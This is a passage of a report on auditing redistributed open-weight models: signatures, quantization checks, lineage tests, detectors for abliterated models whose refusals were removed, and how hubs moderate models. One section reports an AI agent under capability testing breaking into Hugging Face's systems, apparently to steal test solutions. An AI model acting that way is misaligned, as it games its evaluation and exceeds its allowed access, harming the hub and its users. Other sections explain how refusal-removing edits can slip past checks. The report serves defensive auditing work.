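The chip company NVIDIA adopted the standard early. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed all its own models in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that OMS has also been integrated into Kaggle, Google's hub, and describes a prototype there that signs models automatically on upload. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* set out maturity levels for organisations that want to adopt signing, with separate guidance for model producers and users.

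Model signing is least common among redistributed models, where auditors need it most. NVIDIA's signatures cover models that come directly from the developer. Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files, which make up about 89.5% of quantized models on Hugging Face, are redistributed without signatures or any verifiable record of how they were made. Ordinary software has a standard called SLSA for documenting how a program was built from its source code. An equivalent for quantized models would record the original model's hash, the conversion tool and its settings, so that someone else could repeat the conversion.

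### When quantization breaks the match

Quantization rewrites nearly every weight, so the hash of a quantized file can't match the original's, and the original publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file. A mismatch is therefore not evidence of tampering. Even two faithful quantized copies of the same model can have different hashes if their uploaders used different settings or wrote different descriptions in the metadata.

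The best way to check a quantized copy is to repeat the conversion. An auditor downloads the trusted original, quantizes it with the same version of the same tool and the same settings, and compares the result with the candidate. Hashing only the weights avoids false alarms from the metadata, but the auditor then has to check the chat template separately. If the weights match, the candidate is a faithful copy. If they don't, it may still be faithful, because the auditor may have used the wrong settings. Some quantization methods use a sample of text to decide which weights need the most precision, and the auditor can't repeat the conversion exactly without that text.

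When exact repetition isn't possible, the auditor can check whether the differences are small enough to be rounding errors. In a simple form of quantization, a group of weights shares a step size s, and the file stores each weight w as a whole number q of steps. Rounding to the nearest step means that

|w − s · q| ≤ s / 2

With a step of 0.02, no stored weight should differ from the original by more than 0.01. The following values are invented:

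| Original weight | Expected after rounding | Value in candidate | Difference from original | Could be rounding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.047 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.007 | Yes |
| −0.093 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.007 | Yes |
| 0.014 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.106 | No |

The limit doesn't apply to every method. GPTQ, for example, adjusts some weights to compensate for rounding errors in others, so a faithful copy can contain larger differences.

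A more serious problem is that abliteration can stay within the limit. Removing one direction from a table with 4,096 rows changes a typical weight by only about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the weights' usual size, if the direction is spread evenly across the rows. The steps in a four-bit format are much larger than that, so every weight could pass the test even though the model had lost its refusals.

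The auditor should therefore also examine the differences together and look for one dominant pattern, as Hurtado's weight signal does. Quantizing the trusted original with a similar method shows how large the strongest pattern should normally be. If the candidate's strongest pattern is much larger, someone probably edited the model before quantizing it. The auditor still needs a behavioural test, because even a faithful conversion can weaken refusal, as Kadadekar found.

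### Testing whether one model derives from another

An auditor cannot exactly reproduce a fine-tuned or merged model unless the uploader publishes the full recipe, but can still test whether the model descends from the parent named on its model card.

One kind of test for a model's origin relies on the order of its internal units. Each layer contains thousands of units, and swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect matching units to be in the same positions in separately trained models. But a fine-tuned model normally keeps the order of the model it was made from.

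The auditor measures how similar each unit in the candidate is to the unit in the same position in the supposed parent, and averages the results. Next, the auditor shuffles the candidate's units N times and repeats the measurement. If k of the shuffled versions match the parent at least as well as the real one does, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

If none of 999 shuffles does as well, p is 0.001. An auditor who accepts a claim of descent only when p is 0.001 or less will wrongly link at most about one in 1,000 unrelated models to the parent.

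That rate is low for one model, but across 8,608 unrelated repositories, the number in Sokhansanj's survey, the test could produce about nine false matches. With 99,999 shuffles and a limit of 0.00001, the expected number of false matches falls below 0.1.

The chance of missing a real derivative is harder to control, because it depends on how much the uploader changed. The auditor has to estimate this chance from models with a known history. If the test detects every one of 50 known derivatives, it could still miss up to about 6% of similar ones. Results for light fine-tunes may not apply to heavy merges, and an uploader can deliberately disguise a model's origin.

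Other tests compare how models process text, not their units. Xu and Sheng's method uses directions related to refusal. It would reject many genuine merges if the threshold were strict, and loosening the threshold would make it accept more unrelated models.

Even a correct match proves only that the models are related. The candidate may descend from the supposed parent, or both may descend from an earlier model. An abliterated copy would also pass easily, since it keeps nearly everything about the original except its refusal behavior. An auditor can use the test to choose which original to compare with the copy, but not to determine whether the copy still refuses harmful requests.

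### Whether to rely on the hub alone

Much of this evidence comes from one source, Hugging Face, which delivers the file, displays its hash, records its revisions and shows who uploaded it. In July 2026, an intruder broke into part of the company's production systems.

The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on its ability to find and exploit software flaws. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the problems itself.

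Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. In the later reconstruction, it concluded that the agent accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that such findings have limits. For example, the absence of unauthorised software releases doesn't prove that the agent never had the access needed to make one.

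The disclosure therefore gives deployers no specific reason to distrust the models they downloaded, but it is a good reason not to rely on a hub alone to prove a model's identity. Someone who gained full control of a hub could replace a model, its displayed hash and its model card together, and all three would still match.

A signature avoids this problem if the publisher keeps the private key elsewhere and deployers get the public key from another source, such as the publisher's website. An intruder on the hub could then delete the signature but couldn't forge a valid one. Automatic signing during upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, is more convenient but may offer less protection. If the hub controls the signing, someone who takes over the hub or steals an uploader's account might get a valid signature for a false model.

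Most redistributed copies have no signature, so their deployers need a simpler check. The tutoring company can record the file's hash when it first downloads the model and store it on its own systems. A hash recorded before 9 July that still matches in August would prove that the file hadn't changed during the intrusion, whatever had happened on Hugging Face's servers. It wouldn't prove that the file was genuine when first downloaded. To check that, the company could compare the file with a copy that the publisher distributes through a second, independent service.

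## Running a reproducible audit across a hub

The tutoring company had one model to audit and could adapt its checks along the way. A research team or platform operator that audits thousands of repositories needs a fixed procedure so that others can check its results. It has to decide in advance which models to study, how to choose among them and how to test them. It also has to record enough for others to repeat the work after uploaders have changed or deleted some of the files.

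### Choosing the models

The population is the full set of repositories the audit is meant to describe, such as every language model on Hugging Face that names Llama 3.1 8B as its parent. Uploaders constantly add and remove repositories, so auditors should define the population from a dated snapshot. Hugging Face recommends that researchers start with ready-made snapshots of its metadata. One of these, cfahlgren1's *hub-stats / models.parquet*, is a 462-megabyte file with a SHA-256 hash. If the auditors publish the hash, another team can start from exactly the same list.

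Han and Takahashi documented how they chose their four originals, which had the most fine-tunes in a ranking of small models on 7 January 2026. But they picked the final checkpoints by hand, so another team could repeat the search and end up with different models.

Keyword searches need more checking. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face that used 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30.3% as false hits. 10a Labs acknowledges that it didn't compare these decisions with human labels. Some of the 12,360 remaining repositories may be false hits, and GPT-5 may have rejected some that belonged in the set. A person could have estimated both error rates by reading a few hundred of the kept entries and a few hundred of the rejected ones.

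A simple random sample of the whole hub would contain very few altered models. If 6,500 of 3 million models were altered, a sample of 500 would include about one. The team can instead divide the population into groups, sample each group separately, and scale up the results. Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 derivatives have a label such as "abliterated" and 19,000 don't. The team tests 200 from each group and finds that 160 of the labelled models and 2 of the others have lost their refusals. The estimated total is

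1,000 × 160/200 + 19,000 × 2/200 = 800 + 190 = 990

or about 5% of the population. Dividing the 162 altered models by the 400 tested would have given 40%, because the sample contains far too many labelled models. The estimate for the unlabelled group is also very uncertain. With 2 altered models in a sample of 200, the true number among the 19,000 could be anywhere from about 20 to nearly 700, so the team would learn most by testing more unlabelled models.

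A team that selects models by popularity should record each download count with its date. In the Hugging Face forum post *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who saved the counts daily reported that even the all-time totals sometimes fell.

### Pinning each model

The weights in a repository can change while its name stays the same, so the auditor should pin each model by its commit hash, which identifies one saved state. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the download function requires the full hash, not the seven-character abbreviation.

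The owner of an account name can change too. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone else can register its name. They registered abandoned names still listed in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues and uploaded their own models under the old model names. When they deployed these models through the catalogues, they gained access to the environments that ran them. A request for the original commit hash would probably have failed, because the new repository had a different history. Google now checks its catalogue for orphaned models every day.

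Different names can also refer to the same weights. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models develop during training, required every checkpoint in a series to have a different hash. The check failed for Pythia-2.8B, a research model, because files labelled as the standard version contained the same weights as a version trained on deduplicated data. Checking the file size or loading the model would not have revealed the mistake. A hub audit that doesn't compare hashes could count one model twice.

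Pinning a version doesn't keep it online. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that open weights make stable versions possible but don't guarantee them, since a model can change or become unavailable. In a survey, 10a Labs counted 936 compressed copies of uncensored models from an account named Triangle104. The account and its models later disappeared from Hugging Face, so an auditor who had saved only the links could no longer test the models.

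Private copies would solve this problem, but 20,000 models of 16 gigabytes each would take up 320 terabytes. The auditor can at least record a hash of every weight file, so that another team can recognise an identical copy elsewhere.

### Fixing the test before scoring

The team should settle everything that could change a score before it sees any results. This includes the prompts, the system prompt, the chat template, the software versions, the decoding settings (such as temperature and maximum answer length), the guard model and the threshold for a flag.

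Han and Takahashi compared several ways of combining the labels from their three guard models, and the choice made a large difference. For the eight Llama derivatives, the average gain from their safety patch was 8.5 points under majority voting, but 26.6 points from the same votes when a single vote for refusal was enough. They chose majority voting, which gave the more modest result, but they compared the rules on the answers that also supplied their headline figures. Choosing the rule beforehand would have ruled out any suspicion that the results influenced the choice.

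An audit should also check the guard model against human labels. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested each of 20 original and abliterated systems on 100 prompts, balanced between harmful and harmless. It used several judges, compared them with human labels on a small subset, and measured how the choice of judge affected the results.

A threshold is reproducible only if the calibration figures are too. Hurtado's combined score depends on the averages and standard deviations of the calibration set, so two teams could get the same measurements from a model and still disagree on whether to flag it. For example, the invented merge that scored 0.25 earlier would score 0.75 if the set's average activation gap were 0.8 instead of 0.6.

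*SafeTune* can save the settings for a whole run in one configuration file, which the team can keep under version control. But an option typed on the command line overrides the file, so the team should save the exact command too. Even with identical settings, different hardware may round numbers differently and occasionally change a word in the model's output. Another team should still expect very similar compliance rates.

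### A sample manifest entry

A manifest is a table with one entry for each checkpoint, including those that the team later excludes. SimpleAudit, the tool presented in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), saves the identities of the tested model and the judge, the sampling settings, the versions of the test scenarios, the scoring rules, the transcript, the verdict and the number of tokens used. A hub audit must also record where each checkpoint came from and why the team selected it. The values in this example are invented, and a real entry would give the hashes in full.

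| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Population snapshot | 1 December 2026, SHA-256 4be1…07ac |
| Sampling group | Unlabelled derivatives, 200 of 19,000 selected |
| Repository and commit | example-user/maths-merge, 9f27…d310 |
| Weight file | SHA-256 c85a…41ee, 16-bit safetensors |
| Chat template | SHA-256 70d2…b96f, differs from the publisher's by two lines |
| Declared parent | Named on the model card, supported by a weight comparison |
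| Reference model | Publisher's repository, commit 1ac4…88e5, signature valid |
| Prompts | Version 1.2, 200 harmful and 100 harmless, SHA-256 e613…5f09 |
| System prompt | None |
| Software and hardware | Inference program version 3.4, graphics card model |
| Decoding | No random sampling, at most 1,024 new tokens |
| Guard model | Name and commit, final answer and reasoning trace labelled separately |
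| Detector | Activation gap 0.9, weight signal 0.9, score 0.25, threshold 0.1 |
| Calibration | Averages 0.6 and 0.6, standard deviations 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Behavioural result | 11 of 200 harmful requests answered, reference 8 of 200 |
| Status | Included, flagged by the detector, no clear loss of refusals |
| Test date and reviewer | 4 December 2026, reviewer B |

Readers can use this entry to see where two audits differ. If a second team gets the same detector score but a different behavioural result, it can compare the prompts, template and guard model without repeating the weight comparison.

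### Hurtado's audit as a documented case

Hurtado documented the path from a list of public models to the set used in the evaluation:

| Step | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Registered | 273 |
| Fully processed, with a guard label and detector scores | 71 |
| Excluded because they still refused | 14 |
| Kept as altered models | 57 |
| Harmless modifications used for comparison | 37 |
| Final evaluation set | 94 |

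Computing limits caused the largest loss. Hurtado had to download each model in full and run both the guard model and the detector on a single workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory. Hurtado says that the budget determined how many models were tested and that the results played no part in the selection, but the paper doesn't give the order of testing. If small models went first, the 71 may differ from the other 202.

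Excluding the 14 models that still refused also affects the false alarm rate. A deployer who wants to know whether a model has lost its refusals would count a flag on any of them as a false alarm. With the threshold chosen from the whole set, the audit wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless models (14%). Including the 14 would put the rate between 10% (5 of 51) and 37% (19 of 51), depending on how many of them the detector flagged. Hurtado had the scores for those 14 models and could have reported the figure. The high end is plausible because the weight signal also responds to edits that fail to remove refusals.

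Hurtado's records cover most of what a second team would need to repeat the audit. For each checkpoint, the manifest lists the repository, revision, model family, type of alteration, guard label, scan date, and whether it was in the final set. The 500 harmful prompts came from three public test sets: AdvBench (379), JailbreakBench (63), and HarmBench (58). Hurtado recorded the random seed and hashes of the source files. The guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, ran without random sampling and could produce at most 256 new tokens.

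Hurtado documented the study well but offered the code, the manifest and the results for each type of alteration only on request, with a public release planned. A web search in December 2026 found no such release, so outsiders can't yet repeat the study from public materials alone. They also can't resolve simple questions that the manifest would quickly settle, such as whether the 37 harmless models are part of the 273-model registry. The paper describes them as part of it in one place and as "separate" in another.

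### Triage in order of cost

An audit of thousands of models should begin with checks that take little time and compute, and use more demanding ones where they could change a decision. Every model should get the file scan.

| Stage | What it can decide | Published running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Metadata | Which models to examine first | One 462-megabyte file for a snapshot |
| 2. File scan | Whether a file contains a known danger | None found, but Hugging Face already scans uploads |
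| 3. Origin | Whether the file is an exact copy, or which reference to use | None found |
| 4. Weights and activations | Whether internal changes justify a behavioural test | 10 to 40 seconds for an AMS scan |
| 5. Behavioural test | Whether the model answers more harmful requests than its reference | 30 to 60 minutes for HarmBench |
| 6. Human review | Whether the evidence supports a published finding | None found |

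Auditors can use metadata to decide which models to check first, but not to clear a model. If the origin check shows that a model's weights match the reference exactly, the auditor can skip the weight comparison and check only the template and settings. For other models, the origin check has to come before the weight comparison because the comparison needs the right reference.

How long the fourth stage takes depends on the method. Google reports that a version of the AMS scan with fewer concepts is about 40% faster than the standard one. Han and Takahashi needed one to two minutes on an older data-centre card to load a model with one to two billion weights and read its activations for about 6,000 prompts. Neither source gives a price per checkpoint, and Hurtado gives no time for the two-signal audit, which also has to compare large tables of weights.

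Downloading models may take longer than scanning them. An eight-billion-weight model at 16-bit precision is about 16 gigabytes and takes just over two minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Downloading 20,000 such models at that rate would take a month. Scanning them all with AMS would take two to nine days on one machine, while testing them all with HarmBench would take 14 to 27 months.

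The auditor should also run the behavioural test on a random sample of unflagged models to estimate how many altered models the audit missed. If all 300 models in such a sample refused normally, up to 1% of unflagged models could still be altered.

### How many flags would be right

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when altered models are rare. Let A be the number of altered models, H the number of other models, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

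share of flags that are right = (d × A) / (d × A + f × H)

On model families left out of the calibration, Hurtado's combined score detected 90% of altered models and wrongly flagged 11% of unaltered ones. The table applies these rates to two illustrative cases. The first assumes 6,500 altered models, about the number openly labeled as altered in July 2026, among 3 million models in total. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the hub has more than 3 million models. The second case assumes that the auditor has already narrowed the search to 20,000 derivatives, of which 1,000 are altered.

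| | Whole hub | Preselected derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Altered models | 6,500 | 1,000 |
| Altered models flagged | 5,850 | 900 |
| Other models flagged | 329,285 | 2,090 |
| All flags | 335,135 | 2,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.7% | 30% |

Testing all 335,135 flagged models for half an hour each would take one machine 19 years. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2% for half the flags in the first illustration to be right. To show that a detector is that accurate, a researcher would need to test roughly 1,500 harmless models without a false alarm, and Hurtado had 37.

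Testing the 2,990 flagged models in the second illustration is manageable: it would take two to four months on one machine, or about a week on 16. If the behavioural test confirmed 95% of the altered models and wrongly confirmed 5% of the others, it would leave about 855 correct findings and 105 false ones, making 89% of the findings correct. This assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to misclassify the same models, that share would be lower.

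Neither illustration is a forecast, because the number of altered models without labels is unknown and the detector couldn't run on much of the hub, including image models and language models with no trusted reference. The error rates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is 3% to 22%, so the share of correct flags in the second illustration could be between 18% and 61%, even if everything else stayed the same.

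The models on a hub also differ from those in Hurtado's evaluation, whose harmless group lacked quantized copies and models with strengthened safety. A keyword search would probably select more merges and unusual fine-tunes than a random sample would, which could raise the false-positive rate. Uploaders who know about the detector may try to evade it, which would lower the detection rate.

Quantized copies are a particular problem for activation scans. Google reports that quantization changed the AMS separation by less than 5% and concludes that quantized models are safe to scan. But if the separation hardly changes even in copies that have lost most of their refusals, like some of Kadadekar's, the scan would pass them. A team should measure false-positive and false-negative rates on a sample from its own population before relying on any of these figures.

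### Auditing again after a change

An audit result applies to one commit. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models and found 148 naming practices. According to their summary, about 41% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the version in the model's name nor the documentation. An auditor who waits for a new version number will therefore miss many updates.

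A new commit doesn't always require a new test, because correcting a spelling mistake on the model card also creates one. The auditor can compare the hashes of individual files with those in the manifest:

- If the weights changed, the auditor should repeat every stage from the file scan onwards.
- If only the chat template changed, the old weight comparison still holds, but the model needs another file scan and behavioural test.
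- If only the declared parent changed, the auditor should check the origin again and repeat any comparison that used the wrong reference.

A new guard model or threshold can also change an audit's result, even when the checkpoint is the same. When either changes, the team should rescore a set of old checkpoints with both the old and new versions of the audit, so that readers can tell a change in the models from a change in the measurement. It should also keep the earlier results, since some deployers may still be using an older commit.

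### Letting the uploader contest a flag

In the second illustration, seven in ten flags were wrong, so publishing them immediately would falsely accuse the uploaders of about 2,090 repositories. Hurtado treats a flag only as a reason for manual review. Seeing the separate signals also helps an uploader respond. If only the weight signal is high, the uploader might explain that the model is a merge and point to the recipe.

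Whatever appeal rights the law provides, an audit team can offer a simple procedure:

1. Send the uploader the commit, file hashes, reference model, signal values, threshold and summary of the behavioural test before publishing.
2. Allow a fixed period for a reply, except when the files contain active malware.
3. Let the uploader dispute specific points, such as the choice of reference, the template or the guard model's labels.
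4. Ask someone who didn't make the original decision to repeat the disputed step.
5. Publish the outcome with the uploader's explanation, and correct the manifest if the flag was wrong.

This process should treat the uploader's intent and the model's behaviour separately. An uploader may show that refusals disappeared by accident, which answers an accusation of bad intent, but deployers still need to know that the model refuses less. If the uploader fixes the model, the new commit should get its own entry, and the finding about the old commit should stay in place.

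Giving uploaders too much detail about an audit could help them train a model to evade the next one, so the audit team can share the scores but keep some test prompts private. If the team publishes a hash of the private prompts before the audit begins, it can later prove to an independent reviewer that it didn't change them.

### What to publish and what to withhold

The team should normally publish its code, search terms, selection rules, settings, calibration figures and error rates. It should also account for every excluded model. Harmful answers and newly altered weights are exceptions, because other people could use them directly. Hurtado withheld all altered weights and raw harmful answers, and reported only overall rates from the guard model.

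Withholding the answers prevents outsiders from checking whether the guard model labelled them correctly. *When No Benchmark Exists* publishes all its raw audit records, including transcripts. For a test that produces dangerous instructions, a reasonable compromise is to publish a label and a hash for each answer and let vetted reviewers read the text. The reviewers could use the hashes to confirm that they had received the original answers, and could estimate the labelling errors themselves.

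Sharing some tools also requires care. Han and Takahashi's safety patch strengthens refusal, but someone could reverse it to weaken refusal. They plan to publish their evaluation code and test splits if a venue accepts the paper, and to release the patches in stages after a review of possible misuse.

A public manifest of altered models could help people who want such models find them. That risk is small for repositories with "uncensored" in their names, which anyone can find with a search, but greater for capable models whose loss of refusals nobody has advertised. For the unadvertised models, the team could publish only totals, give the repository names to the platform operator and the uploaders, and offer the full manifest to other auditors.

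Active malware calls for a faster response, because every further download could harm someone. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which presents a malware detector for model files, describes reporting all the real malicious models it found to Hugging Face's security team. One of the models contacted a server hosted by Amazon Web Services, so it was also reported to Amazon. Hugging Face removed that model within two days, and Amazon acted on the server.

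## How platforms have enforced their rules

Hubs have a clear reason to remove malware, because a malicious file harms whoever opens it. The harm from a model that no longer refuses requests depends on how people use it, which could be to write a phishing script or a scene for a crime novel. Platform operators therefore need a way to decide which altered models to remove. Much of the evidence on how they decide concerns image models, because researchers and journalists have followed several bans on them in detail.

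### Why a model is harder to moderate than a post

A moderator can judge whether a post breaks a rule by reading it. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) give two reasons why judging a model is harder.

A model can contain content that nobody would find by looking at its page. Language models memorise some of their training text. GPT-J, an early open-weight model, memorised at least 1% of its training text. A model can also combine facts from several sources into something that appeared in none of them, such as a profile of a private person. The operator may learn of such content only after many people have downloaded the model.

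The other is that a model is a tool, so the harm depends on what people do with it. Gorwa and Veale describe three things an operator could judge:

- **Intended use** is what the uploader made the model for. An operator can often infer it from the title and model card, so it is the cheapest to check.
- **Realised misuse** is what people have actually done with the model. The operator needs evidence from outside the platform.
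- **Potential use** is what the model could do, whatever the uploader wanted. The operator has to assess its capabilities and the risks they create.

The behavioural tests and detectors described earlier mostly give evidence of how a model could be used, so an operator whose rules depend on intent can't act on an audit result alone.

### The first cases

Hugging Face had no content policy when it faced its first major dispute, in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful board on 4chan. Kilcher let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

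Three days later, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo and one-click deployment. Hugging Face eventually blocked all access. According to Gorwa and Veale, staff explained that they had found no licence or access restriction that would limit the model to research.

In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited a ban on political activities in the licence of a tool used to make it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Hugging Face later said that the rightsholder had requested the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure. Uploaders can choose almost any licence, so an operator that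 enforces them all may have to interpret vague terms like "political" in each one.

GitHub, which mainly hosts software code, had similar disputes earlier. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, but Gorwa and Veale still found copies there in autumn 2023. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email server, while hackers were exploiting the same flaws. Security researchers objected because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub then drafted a broad rule against malware that supports active attacks, but after consulting users it adopted a narrower one covering attacks that use GitHub itself to deliver malware.

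### What the current rules judge

Hugging Face's current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, which archives platforms' terms, last captured it on 21 October 2026 and had recorded no changes since it began tracking the policy that May.

The policy's rules on cyberattacks mainly concern the purpose of the content. The text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* bans content "designed to" damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The second ban suits viruses better than models. Read literally, it could cover much of the hub, since almost any good programming model can write malicious code if someone asks and it doesn't refuse.

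Hugging Face judges sexual content mainly by consent. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the law is still changing and that a focus on consent helps to avoid enabling harm. The company also considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

One clause requires users, before uploading a model, to take steps to minimise the risk that it "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Because the clause concerns what a model can do, it would apply even to an uploader with good intentions. ConductAtlas's index describes it as a duty for Australian users.

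None of these clauses mentions removing refusals. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model stripped of its safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for attacks. Hugging Face can still act, because its policy reserves the right to moderate content outside the listed categories.

GitHub states more clearly how it judges a project. It bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, sexual material involving minors, or violent extremist propaganda. It examines a project's configuration, marketing, documentation, external links and the kind of support its maintainers offer, which makes it harder to escape the rule with a disclaimer. In cybersecurity, GitHub does not remove code for its capability alone. It allows code that could serve either attack or defence, and assumes that the people posting it mean well.

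Since May 2025, Civitai, a hub for image models, has banned models made to reproduce a real person's likeness, whether or not anyone uses them for pornography. A rule about subject matter is easier to apply than one about intent, but this one also excludes satire.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, compared the written policies of Civitai, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub linked to Alibaba, with those of four other hubs that host image models. By their reading, ModelScope restricts the widest range of sexual content of the three, and also restricts likenesses of real people, hate, political misinformation and copyright infringement. The comparison does not cover how each hub's moderators decide whether a model breaks the rules.

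They list Hugging Face as restricting models of real people, but that reading of its policy is also open to dispute. 404 Media, in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids such models. The policy does forbid sexual content made without consent, so the disagreement is about models that can produce such content but also have other uses.

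| Platform | What the rules mainly judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Purpose, consent and use | No content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems |
| GitHub | Purpose, inferred partly from marketing and support | No projects that encourage making fake nudes without consent |
| Civitai | What the model depicts | No models of real people |
| ModelScope | Subject matter | Restrictions on sexual content and political misinformation |

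None of these rules bases a decision on tests of the model itself. Civitai came closest in 2023, when it scanned uploaded images automatically and had people review new images from models marked as depicting a real person or a minor. These checks covered only sample outputs, and the human review relied on uploaders to mark their models honestly.

There is little evidence about how Ollama enforces its rules. Wang and colleagues did not study it, and the malicious file that KIberblick found there is weak evidence of how Ollama treats models with weakened refusals.

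### Measures short of removal

Hugging Face can respond to a report in several ways without deleting the model. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes the policy's list, and Hugging Face has described others in its newsletter. Some leave the model as easy to download as before:

- **Labels.** The "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag puts a warning in front of the repository page, which visitors can click past. In no-mad, in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, a staff member asks for the tag on a repository through its public discussion page.
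- **Lower visibility.** The company can "unrank" a model so that fewer people come across it in trending lists and feeds.
- **Changes by the uploader.** Staff can ask for a clearer model card or other modifications.
- **Limits on interaction.** Staff can restrict interactions with the content.

Other measures restrict access to the files or to ways of running them:

- **Gating.** Users must accept conditions, and usually share contact details with the uploader, before they can download the files.
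- **Making a repository private.** The company can ask the uploader to do this, which hides the model from the public.
- **Switching off demos and one-click deployment.** People can still download the model but need more skill to run it.
- **Disabling access.** Nobody can download the files from that repository, though existing copies still work.

GitHub has a similar step short of removal. If someone uses a dual-purpose security tool in a widespread attack through GitHub, the company may require users to log in before they can download it. GitHub says this restriction is temporary where feasible. It removes the tool entirely only as a last resort, and project owners can appeal.

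Most of these measures do little against a determined user. Gorwa and Veale note that hubs don't verify the contact details that users give to pass a gate, and suggest that gating may be more "friction theatre" than protection. Meta used a stricter gate when it released Llama 2 on Hugging Face, where only people on a list of approved email addresses could download it. But someone has to vet the applicants for such a list, and an uploader who wants to spread an uncensored model has no reason to do so.

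According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion on its page. This lets the uploader respond, but it also draws attention to what the model can do. An auditor who finds that a capable model has lost its refusals, and that its page doesn't mention this, would do better to email Hugging Face's safety address. An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

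### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

Civitai announced its ban on models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media had earlier reported that people were using such models to make pornography of women without their consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them.

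Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. In July 2025, 404 Media used their list to find more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them. But a separate website linked to the copy when users entered a model's old name, address or SHA-256 hash.

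Hugging Face could probably have used the researchers' list of hashes to find exact copies among new uploads. Staff would still have had to decide whether each matching model broke Hugging Face's own rules. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, for example, and could have been used for satire. The figure of 5,000 therefore counts the models that survived Civitai's ban and doesn't measure how often Hugging Face failed to enforce its own policy.

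Some of the copies clearly broke Hugging Face's policy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of explicitly named models for making pornography of female celebrities. One, which had been online for almost five months, produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Transformer that the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report examples. Tousignant did not answer a follow-up question about whether the company was looking for such models itself. After Transformer sent the addresses of the models in its article, Hugging Face removed some of them, but on 24 July others were still up and the main uploaders still had their accounts. Difficulty in finding the remaining models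 can't explain why they stayed up, because the company had their addresses.

### Banned models in an archive

In a larger study of what happened to banned models, Wang and colleagues searched eight hubs for image models that openly advertised a service prohibited or restricted by at least one major hub. They searched with 99 keywords and classified the results with GPT-5, which yielded 23,947 models as of May 2026. Two people checked a sample of 500 classifications and found that about 88% of the harmful categories GPT-5 had assigned were correct.

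One of the eight hubs, CivArchive, publishes no content policy and preserves access to models that other hubs have removed. It accounted for 8,318 of the models. Bans had removed 997 of these (12%) from Civitai, but users could still reach them through the archive.

The 997 models are 12% of the archive's models in the study and about 4% of all 23,947 models. The 12% is not the share of banned models that survive. To calculate that, the researchers would have needed a list of everything Civitai had banned, including models that no archive saved.

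CivArchive mostly provides descriptions and links, while other platforms store the files. Links for about a quarter of its 8,318 models led to Hugging Face. The researchers traced them to 3,820 files in 942 repositories, uploaded by 424 accounts. Fewer than 12% of these repositories carried the "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. About 80% had an empty model card or none at all, so moderators could not have judged most of them by their descriptions. However, staff could have reviewed all the files by checking the 942 repositories.

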